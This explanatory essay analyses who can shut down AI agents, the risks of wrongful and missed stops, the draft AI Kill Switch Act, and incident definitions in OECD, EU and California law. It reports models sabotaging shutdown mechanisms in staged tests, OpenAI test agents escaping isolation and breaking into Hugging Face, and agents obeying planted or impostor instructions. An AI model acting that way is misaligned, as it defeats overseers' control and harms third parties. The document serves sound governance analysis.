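# Limits on the power to shut down AI agents

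## Who can stop an AI agent, and how that power can be misused

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as web browsers, program code and payment services. It can book a train seat, for example, rather than just recommend a train as a chatbot would. Because agents act in the world, someone has to be able to halt them when they do damage. Several parties already can: the person using the agent, the company that runs it, the company that owns the computers it runs on, the websites it visits, and governments. Any of them can also halt an agent that is doing no harm. Limits on shutdown power are legal rules, contract terms and technical designs meant to prevent this without delaying necessary shutdowns.

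A stop is any act that halts or limits an agent, from a pause or a withdrawn permission to a full shutdown. Shutdown power is the technical ability, or the legal right, to stop an agent that someone else is using. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains why a stop can work even when the agent does not cooperate. The language model at the agent's core only produces text. If it writes a request to send an email or buy shoes, an ordinary program, which holds the passwords, has to carry the request out. Whoever controls that program, the passwords or the connection can therefore halt the agent.

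### One shopping errand and the five parties who can end it

etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026) reports that Maia Bittner, head of product at the financial technology firm Imprint, asked Meta's agent Muse to order windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone. About 17 hours later, Muse told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error and suggested that she buy the wipers on Amazon herself.

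This use is low-stakes because the worst likely outcome is small, reversible and confined to people who accepted the risk. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* describes a Visa test of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, they bought something that did not match the shopper's requirements, but the shopper usually just has to return a parcel. The same product could be put to a higher-stakes use if the household also gave it their bank password.

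The household can stop the errand with the least disruption to others. It knows best what it wanted, and it can close the session, change the shop password or cancel the card. But users may be careless or have many agents running in the background, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems*. One remedy is an "oversight layer", software that flags a doubtful action and lets a person reject it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss such layers in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and expect people to ignore the flags if they come too often. They also suspect that AI companies will hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the company money.

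The deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system and serves it to users, can also stop an agent. Often it also developed the model. It has the fullest view of the agent's activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a deployer can in principle see everything the agent receives and produces, though it may choose not to store this data out of respect for privacy. It can end one session, suspend one customer or withdraw a model from all customers, and each broader action cuts off service to more bystanders. The deployer cannot see what happens inside someone else's system, so if the shopping agent passes a malicious instruction to a second company's agent, the first deployer will not see what that agent does with it.

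The compute provider supplies the hardware or cloud service on which the agent runs. It can see how much computing a customer uses and could infer more if it looked, but a single order for wipers would be hard to notice. Deployers can process many users' requests together on the same machine, so shutting it off to stop one household's agent would also stop other people's agents. But when someone runs a downloadable model on rented hardware, there is no deployer between them and the compute provider, which may then be the only company able to halt the whole agent.

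A service provider, meaning the operator of a website, platform or tool that the agent uses, sees only the requests that reach its own service. A retailer such as AutoZone can cancel an order, refuse a login, revoke an access token or block an internet address. Blocking an address can also shut out customers who share it but have no agent, and the blocked agent can still go to another shop. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate entrances for automated traffic that a site could close in an emergency while still serving human customers. Closing a channel would also shut out harmless agents.

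Governments see the least of what an agent is doing. They depend on complaints, investigators and what companies hand over, and they usually have to order someone else to shut the agent down. Such an order can have wide effects. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Until then, a household whose shopping agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost it, regardless of the household's nationality or what the agent was buying.

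Roughly speaking, the parties that know least about an agent's task have shutdown powers that affect the most bystanders. The deployer is the exception, because it can see the task well and can choose between narrower and broader shutdowns. This makes it the natural party to stop an agent, but its misuse of that power would also be the hardest for others to notice.

### The escalator button

A missed stop is a failure to halt an agent that was dangerous enough to justify halting. A wrongful stop is the halting, through error or abuse, of an agent that wasn't dangerous enough to justify it. Perez introduces both terms with the example of the red button beside an escalator, which is about as simple as a stop can be. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe.

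Even so, people may fail to press an escalator's emergency stop button when it is needed, or press it when it isn't. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. People can also press the button as a prank. The sudden stop can make riders fall, and because anyone can reach the button, it may be impossible to find out who pressed it.

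Making a stop button easier to use in an emergency also tends to make it easier to misuse, and guarding against misuse tends to make emergency stops harder. For a time, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and the rider was strangled. Boston's authority reminded riders to use the buttons after McCluskey's death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue is little evidence that the campaign works, and it is not yet clear how many needless stops the campaign will cause.

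Wrongly stopping a shopping agent might irritate a household for a few minutes, while failing to stop a capable agent can let it break into another company's systems. But this difference doesn't justify stopping agents at the first sign of trouble, because a stop rarely affects only one agent. A website that blocks one company's agent blocks all that company's customers, and a government order can cut off a whole population's access to a model, including people who use it for important work. Missed stops are also more likely to be recorded than wrongful ones. Perez found no stop in roughly four fifths of the AI incidents he analysed, but a collection of harmful incidents leaves out harmless agents that someone stopped by mistake.

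### Four motives for stopping a harmless agent

Much of the wrongful stopping of AI agents is accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its checks that visitors are human still interrupted the agent. The property site Zillow acknowledges that its defences against data scraping sometimes block agents it permits. In Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), Chris Canal, who heads the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, explains that sites built these defences against fraudsters and hackers, and that legitimate agents trigger them because they behave like programs.

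Commercial advantage is harder to establish as a motive, because a company that acts on it will usually have a respectable reason as well. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse. Amazon has its own feature, Buy for Me, which buys goods from other brands' websites, and it earns money from advertisements that an agent does not look at the way a person does. Advertising has much bigger margins for retailers in general than selling goods, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued over its shopping agent, says the block is meant to protect those advertisements. Amazon answers that Perplexity's agent breaks its access rules, conceals its automated shopping and puts customer data at risk.

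Both sides may be partly right. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has signalled that the company could admit outside agents on suitable commercial terms, and according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, it is reportedly reconsidering the Muse ban. A claimed danger looks doubtful if it disappears once the parties agree on a price. But a contract can include safeguards as well as fees, and Walmart's agreement with Meta limits what Muse may do. The banks have a stronger case. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that move money with shared passwords, a method its finance chief calls "not secure", and a bank would have reason to object to that even if it had nothing to sell. A shop may also be entitled to turn away an agent that endangers nobody, even if the agent did nothing to deserve it.

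The third motive is to control what people lawfully do with their agents. An official might pressure a deployer to stop agents that order a certain book or help organise a protest. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that governments will try to enforce rules on particular running agents, but give no example of this happening. The risk still deserves attention because, when one agent handles a person's reading, shopping and correspondence, a censor could interfere with all three through that agent instead of targeting each separately.

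People with no official position can also abuse the power to stop an agent. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker can send spam under another agent's label so that the innocent agent takes the blame, or flood a reporting system with invented incidents.

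A safeguard that works against one kind of misuse can miss another. Requiring companies to give reasons for blocking an agent quickly exposes honest mistakes, but a company that blocks an agent to protect its advertising can falsely cite security. Checking the identity of whoever sends a stop command can catch an impostor, but it won't prevent a real official from giving an improper order.

### Perez's four questions

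Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of what has to be decided, and breaks any stop down into four questions:

- What can be stopped, at which point, how fast, and with what damage to others? He calls this the technical affordances of the stop.
- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and over whose objection? This is interruption authority.
- What evidence is enough? These are the epistemic triggers, "epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge.
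- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop? This is epistemic standing.

All four questions have short answers for the escalator. Anyone present can stop the whole machine on the evidence of a hazard in plain sight, and recognizing the hazard takes only ordinary eyesight. None of the questions has a short answer for the shopping agent. Blocking it at AutoZone leaves it running elsewhere. Each company in the chain can stop a part, but on Perez's reading of the law, nobody has authority over the whole. The evidence is largely a matter of the deployer's judgment. The household knows what it asked for, the deployer may have the log, and the shop saw the odd requests, but no legal procedure brings their accounts together.

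The June directive shows how these questions apply to a real dispute. Anthropic clearly could cut off access, so that was not at issue. The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with fair and clear rules. Perez saw the main issue as standing, meaning who should make the final decision on whether the model was safe. His framework is good at identifying what a disagreement is about, but it can't settle one because it doesn't specify how serious the danger must be or how strong the proof.

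### From the proposals of 2024 to the incidents of 2026

The idea that outsiders should be able to get a particular agent shut down predates most of the agents now on sale. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, developed it with different co-authors in two papers from 2024. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed agent identifiers, which tie an action to one running agent and to whoever is responsible for it, along with real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. These measures had several purposes, including stopping agents. If a regulator received reports of an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a record of the agent, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. As an early safeguard, the paper also suggested that users could request human review of any action taken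 against their agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a case similar to the household's, which it credits to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. An agent gathers media and shopping recommendations from many websites. By chance, or because an attacker has planted instructions in something it read, it starts to spam discussion forums and overload services, and its user does not notice. Each website blocks the agent and uses its identifier to notify the deployer. After receiving several reports about the same identifier, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user. Without identifiers, each website could still block the agent, but the agent could move on to new services and nobody would connect the complaints. The paper concedes that the disruption might be minor and that deployers might not respond to reports.

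Both papers describe risks in their own proposals. Agents' activity leaves records with a central intermediary, so governments or deployers could watch people's affairs more easily than before. A few compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from approved deployers, people would have to accept whatever those deployers did. A forged identifier could lead to false accusations against users who lack the means to defend themselves. The papers therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and recommend keeping services open to agents without identifiers.

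Two years later, both parts of that caution look better founded. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that agents sometimes struggled with even simple tasks. The 2026 holiday season was the first in which agents that complete purchases were widely available, and users of Muse, Grok, Dots and Instinct found their agents blocked on sites where they had worked before. Sites are already blocking agents though they make only 0.4% of the world's online retail transactions, according to the consultancy Bain & Company, cited in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

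The case for fast stops has also grown stronger. The 2024 scenario involved one faulty agent that carried a label and would stop at its deployer's command. In staged tests since then, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Perez is cautious about such figures, because the tests were artificial and a benchmark of realistic, benign situations measured resistance to shutdown at about 16%. He still concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own four days later. If Hugging Face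 had been required to identify the deployer before acting, the agents would have kept running in the meantime.

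## Which events are serious enough to justify a stop

Some stops need no justification, such as when a household closes its own shopping agent's session. Stopping an agent that another person is using does require a reason, and the reason must be stronger when more bystanders would lose service. A threshold defines the kind and size of harm or danger that must be present before the law allows a stop.

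The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system once a "covered incident" has occurred. The OECD, the European Union and California have also defined serious AI incidents, but mainly to decide what companies must report or what officials should count. The difference matters because a needless stop can cut off every customer of a model, which is a more serious harm than the extra paperwork from a needless report.

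### The Hugging Face intrusion and the origins of the bill

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. During an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability, the models reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's production database.

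According to Fox News, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to limited internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or its users' datasets, and the software it publishes was clean. The case is a good test of any threshold for a stop because the reported harm was small but could have been far greater, given how much of other people's software Hugging Face hosts.

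Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Nairametrics calls it a direct response to recent incidents such as the Hugging Face case. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft posted by Lieu's office is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. Lieu also named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill. The draft's early date may explain why the bill's definitions fit the Hugging Face case so badly.

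The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed in the "lame duck" session, before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, with the advantage that his party has now elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the House. The posted draft may differ in detail from the version he introduced, but it matches Broadband Breakfast's description of H.R. 9917 on the size limits, the exclusion of tests, the reporting deadline and the penalties.

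### Four kinds of covered incident

Under the draft, any of these events is a covered incident if it happens outside structured testing:

- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
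- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the damage clause sets a minimum level of harm. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the targets in its title as systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", and ten deaths is a reasonable minimum for catastrophic harm. But the clauses on sabotage, concealment and loss of control apply even if nobody loses any money.

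That is reasonable, because an agent that disables its off switch has removed the means of limiting whatever it does next, and it would be perverse to wait for ten deaths before acting. But the wording covers much more than this case. It sets no minimum for "interference", so it could describe an agent that finishes placing an order before obeying a command to stop. The sabotage clause also doesn't specify who does the sabotaging, so an employee who delays a shutdown because he thinks it's a mistake might trigger it.

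If agents in everyday use resisted shutdown as often as they did in the realistic benchmark that Perez cites, covered incidents would happen every day. The Secretary could then choose which ones to act on, so the threshold would do little to restrain the Secretary.

The loss-of-control clause is broader still. The draft gives four examples:

- The system disobeys its developer or operator in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context".
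- It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

All four are alarming, but the draft introduces them with the word "including", which lawyers usually read as a sign that a list is illustrative. On that reading, any unintended goal meets the definition. In Zittrain's example, planted instructions make a household's agent spam a gardening forum. Neither the developer nor the operator intended that goal, so the agent fits the definition. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may not fit it, however large the sum, because it is pursuing the intended goal badly.

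The definition leaves out the user's intentions. Elsewhere the draft uses the phrase "operator or user", so "operator" probably means the company running the system. An agent is therefore not out of control merely because it ignores the household using it. An agent that faithfully carries out a user's criminal plan might meet the definition, since neither company intended the crime, although it would be odd to say that anyone had lost control of it. Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by making the four examples an exhaustive list.

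### What the size limits leave out

The draft covers only large systems and large companies. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The company must operate that system, or one that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The draft exempts anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

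These limits exempt small firms and researchers from penalties that can reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. They also exclude some of the agents that would be hardest to stop. Someone who downloads a capable model and runs a thousand agents on rented machines has no customers or revenue from them, so the Secretary could not send that person an order. The bill also doesn't cover a small company that sells agents built on a covered model. To stop its agents, the Secretary would have to go through the model's developer, which may be unable to stop them without affecting other customers.

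The revenue test can also exclude new systems. If "such technology" means one particular model, no model can qualify in the year of its release, because it had no revenue the year before. The newest models, which are often the most capable, would all be temporarily exempt. It would make more sense for a regulator to apply the test to a company's whole line of models, but the draft is unclear on this. Falling prices can exempt models more gradually, because a model that cost $110 million to train this year may fall below the limit when cloud computing gets cheaper.

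California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), a 2025 law already in force, avoids the problem with prices by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, instead of using a dollar amount. It requires every developer of a frontier model to report critical safety incidents, and uses a $500 million revenue threshold only to impose extra duties on the largest developers. A calculation threshold also goes out of date, as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

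Under the federal draft, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, weighing the burden on small businesses against national security. The draft does not require similar updates to the definition of "covered incident". The Secretary could therefore bring more companies under the bill while the vague clauses on concealment and loss of control stayed the same.

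### The exclusion of structured testing

Developers deliberately provoke sabotage and deception to study them. Without an exclusion for tests, the staged shutdown experiments that Perez discusses would have repeatedly produced covered incidents, and companies would have had a reason to stop looking for such behavior.

Yet the Hugging Face intrusion also began in a test. OpenAI said it "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Fox News concludes that the bill would probably not have applied. Broadband Breakfast shares that doubt and adds that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, while OpenAI had not released one of the models.

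A lawyer for the government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as something done "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was plainly no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company. But the draft also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes the affair as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, the agents pursued the goal OpenAI gave them by a route it had not authorised, and a clause about unintended goals may not apply even without the exclusion.

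This gap matters more because agents have repeatedly escaped from tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers all published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

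A better exclusion would exempt a test only while its effects stayed inside the test environment. The test would lose its exemption when an agent entered a system whose owner had not agreed to take part. This would protect experiments on deception while still allowing a shutdown order in the Hugging Face case. Such an order would not have ended that intrusion any sooner, because Hugging Face had stopped it before anyone knew whose agents they were, and could at most have prevented another one.

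### Suspending accounts over terms of service

The draft would require companies to maintain several technical capabilities, including the ability to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law, or a violation of the system's terms of service. The company writes the terms of service and can change them, and they commonly forbid things that endanger nobody, such as sharing a login. The clause would apply even if there were only a risk that someone would break them.

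By itself, this clause requires the company to be able to suspend accounts, but not to suspend any. Companies already suspend customers who break their terms. After a covered incident, however, the Secretary may use the emergency power to order "any of the actions" on the list of capabilities, including suspending accounts that might breach the terms of service.

An order can be given only if a covered incident has occurred and the action ordered is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A careful official would take proportionality to mean that only accounts connected with the incident may be suspended, and a court might well agree. But the draft doesn't explicitly require that connection, and the example of the hijacked agent on the gardening forum shows that even a minor incident could satisfy the first condition.

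An official could misuse the clause. Suppose an agent running on a popular model hides an action from its monitoring software. The next day, the Secretary orders the company to suspend the "use pattern" of agents sending messages on behalf of protest organisers, arguing that mass messaging risks a breach of the company's terms. Only the company has the right to contest the order, so the organisers would have to hope that it did.

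Nothing in the draft suggests that its sponsors want this, and the power to suspend accounts has an obvious good use. If attackers have hijacked 200 accounts, suspending those accounts spares everyone else. Congress could keep that benefit by limiting such orders to accounts that took part in the incident or pose a credible risk of another, and by removing the reference to terms of service from what the Secretary may order. Companies could still enforce their own contracts themselves.

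### How the OECD, the EU and California define a serious incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published the most systematic set of definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate harm that has happened from harm that might. An event that leads to harm is an AI incident, and one that "could plausibly lead" to harm is an AI hazard. Both terms have a serious version. A serious AI incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

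- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD leaves each country to decide what "serious" means and sets no numerical threshold. It counts financial loss as harm to property and accepts that several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

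The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same list to define a "serious incident", but it omits harm to communities and includes any infringement, serious or not, of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. A company must report an incident within 2 days if critical infrastructure is involved, within 10 days if someone has died, and otherwise within 15 days.

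That duty applies only to some AI products. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, while a separate article covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to December 2027. The reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models remain on schedule, according to the National Law Review. A shopping agent is therefore more likely to come under these rules because of the model it runs on than because it is used for shopping.

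California's definition of a "critical safety incident" sets a low threshold for some causes of harm and a very high one for others. A single bodily injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

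One clause in SB 53 applies even if no one is injured. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". The federal draft's exemption is broader and covers all structured testing. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has since adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law set much higher minimums of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

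### Five events under four definitions

The table applies each definition to the same five events. It assumes that the agents run on models large enough for the American laws to cover, and that the first four events happen in everyday use. The entries are based on a reading of each definition's wording, and a court or regulator might read it differently.

| Event | Kill Switch Act: covered incident | OECD: serious AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident | California SB 53: critical safety incident |
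|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent buys the wipers after its user tells it to stop | Arguable, as interference with a shutdown instruction | No | No | No |
| Agent deletes its user's inbox | Unlikely if it blundered; arguable if it was pursuing an unintended goal | Unlikely, unless the lost messages were vital | Unlikely, unless the lost messages were vital | No, nobody is hurt |
| Agent obeys planted instructions and spams a forum | Yes, on a literal reading of "loss of control" | No | No | No |
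| Agent pays $1 million to the wrong account | Unlikely: 1% of the damage minimum, and a mistake rather than a goal | Likely, since financial loss counts as harm to property | Possible, if the loss counts as serious harm to property | No: nobody is hurt, and the loss is 0.1% of the property minimum |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Probably not, because it began in a structured test | A serious hazard; less clearly a serious incident | Possible, as serious harm to property | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable |

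Read literally, the federal draft would let the Secretary act over spam on a gardening forum, but probably not over a $1 million loss or the break-in that the draft's sponsors cite to support it. Proportionality would limit what the Secretary could order over the spam, but would not prevent the Secretary from opening a case.

Small changes in the facts can change which definitions an event meets. If the household had instead told its agent to spend no more than $20 and the agent had spent $30, there would have been no shutdown instruction to interfere with, and the event would probably meet none of the four definitions. If the deleted inbox had belonged to a hospital ward and a patient had been seriously harmed, the event would meet the OECD and EU definitions, and perhaps California's.

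The Hugging Face row is the least certain. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include cyberattacks, which suggests that European regulators would expect a report of such an intrusion. In California, the outcome would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself to escape its controls. If they did, the exemption might not protect the company, because it designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception.

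### Waiting for harm or acting on danger

Thresholds based on actual harm are hard to fake. A retailer protecting its advertising cannot invent ten deaths, and an official who wants to silence an agent cannot easily fabricate $100 million in losses. Outsiders can also check afterwards whether the harm occurred. The drawback is that a stop must wait until the harm has happened. Schwab and colleagues studied the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions and found that the prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

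In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases called for a full response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of the alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The exposure did little damage, but an attacker could have used it to cause severe harm, and a rule based only on actual damage would have missed it. Because the researchers chose the cases and wrote the criteria themselves, the exercise shows that such a rule can miss serious incidents but doesn't measure how often this happens.

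They also explain that waiting for harm may be futile, because a developer might see its model help someone make a weapon but never see the attack, which happens outside its systems. They borrow from the World Health Organization, whose member states must report certain diseases, including smallpox, at the first case. Similarly, they would escalate a few kinds of AI event before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

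Danger thresholds have the opposite weakness. The OECD's definition of a "serious hazard" requires only that an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. That suits a monitoring programme, which ought to collect near misses, but it is far too easy to meet as grounds for a stop, since a capable agent with access to email and a bank account could plausibly do serious harm on any day.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets a stricter test of danger. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In practice, the Kill Switch Act's test is also largely one of danger rather than harm. It requires that a covered incident "has occurred", but that incident can be a harmless act of concealment,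 and the Act sets no minimum for how serious the danger must be.

No single threshold can be right for both a pause and a worldwide shutdown, because their costs differ so much. EU law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If *p* is the probability that an agent will cause harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of a stop that would prevent it, the stop is worthwhile on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, for example, is an expected loss of $10 million. Pausing one customer's account might cost a few hundred dollars and would be well worth it. Withdrawing the model from everyone might cost $50 million and, on these figures, would not be worth it. Nobody knows *p* this precisely, and averages are a poor guide to harms that cannot be undone, but a more expensive stop still needs a higher threshold.

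Small harms that accumulate are a problem for both approaches. One agent spamming one forum is a nuisance, but the same fault in a million agents could make many forums unusable. Gomez and colleagues point out that neither SB 53, which refers to "a single incident", nor the EU Act has a working method for adding related events together. EU rules for banks and other financial firms do, requiring firms to combine technical failures that share a cause. They also set several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000. The mistaken $1 million payment would be well above the loss threshold.

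Counting complaints is also open to abuse. An agent used by a hundred million people will eventually exceed any fixed total, even if it is safer than its competitors, and rivals could speed this up by filing complaints of their own. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. This is a better trigger because it distinguishes an agent that has started to malfunction from one that has many users.

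The most promising model for a government stop is California's deception clause, although California uses it only for reporting. The clause applies when an AI system deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Congress could similarly limit the clauses on sabotage, concealment and loss of control to conduct that materially raises the risk of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The forum spam and windscreen wiper cases would then no longer qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion could qualify if Congress also narrowed the exclusion for tests.

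This would make the Secretary's task harder, because predicting damage takes longer than noticing sabotage. The draft uses the same definition of a covered incident to trigger both a company's report to the government, due within 15 days, and an emergency order. Congress could partly address the problem by keeping the broad definition for reports, so that officials learn of small acts of sabotage early, and using the narrower one for orders. The $1 million payment would still not meet the narrower definition, but the bank that handles it can freeze the transfer without shutting down anybody's model.

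## How sure one must be before stopping an agent

A person or program deciding whether to stop an agent has to work from incomplete evidence, such as a monitor's flag or a complaint from a website's operator. They must judge whether the agent is about to do the kind of damage that justifies a stop, and the standard of proof is how sure they must be. Courts use different standards for different stakes. A civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. For AI agents, the developer usually sets the standard when it chooses how sensitive to make its monitoring software.

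### Why an accurate monitor flags mostly harmless agents

Suppose a deployer runs 10 million agent sessions in a month and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are seriously harmful. Its monitor flags 99% of the harmful sessions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That comes to 99 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a deployer that shut down every flagged session would wrongly stop about 100 for each harmful one it caught.

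A second check of the flagged sessions can improve this a great deal. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones:

| Illustrative figures | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | n/a |
| Flagged by the monitor | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

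Adding the second check means that five more sessions are missed. The improvement assumes that the two checks are independent, so the second is no more likely to fail on sessions where the first failed. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the false flags comes from something that misleads both checks, such as a security researcher whose legitimate work looks like hacking. Those 500 sessions would stay flagged, and the share of correct flags would be about 14% instead of 48%. A complaint from a website that the agent visited may be a better second check than another look at the same log because it draws on different evidence, provided the complaint is genuine.

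The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harm is. In OpenAI's July tests, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The illustrative monitor would have flagged about 693 of them and probably no more than one of the others, so almost every flag would have been right. A developer can reasonably act on a single alarm about an experimental model that it is testing for hacking ability, but the same alarm about a shopping agent should be checked first.

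### Weighing a wrongful stop against a missed one

How reliable a flag must be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent will do harm if nobody stops it, *L* the loss that a rightful stop prevents, and *C* the cost of a wrongful stop. On average, stopping the agent prevents a loss of *p* × *L* and imposes a needless cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The stop is worthwhile when

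*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The previous section's simpler rule, which compared *p* × *H* with *C*, included the cost of the stop even when the stop was right. The two rules agree if *L* is the harm prevented minus the cost of the stop.

Suppose a malfunctioning agent would cause a loss of $200. If shutting down a harmless agent destroys $50 worth of half-finished work, a shutdown is justified only when the probability of a malfunction is at least 50/250, or 20%. If pausing a harmless agent costs its customer only $1, a pause requires a probability of at least 1/201, or about 0.5%. A flag that is right 1% of the time therefore justifies a pause but not a shutdown, while a flag confirmed by the independent second check justifies either.

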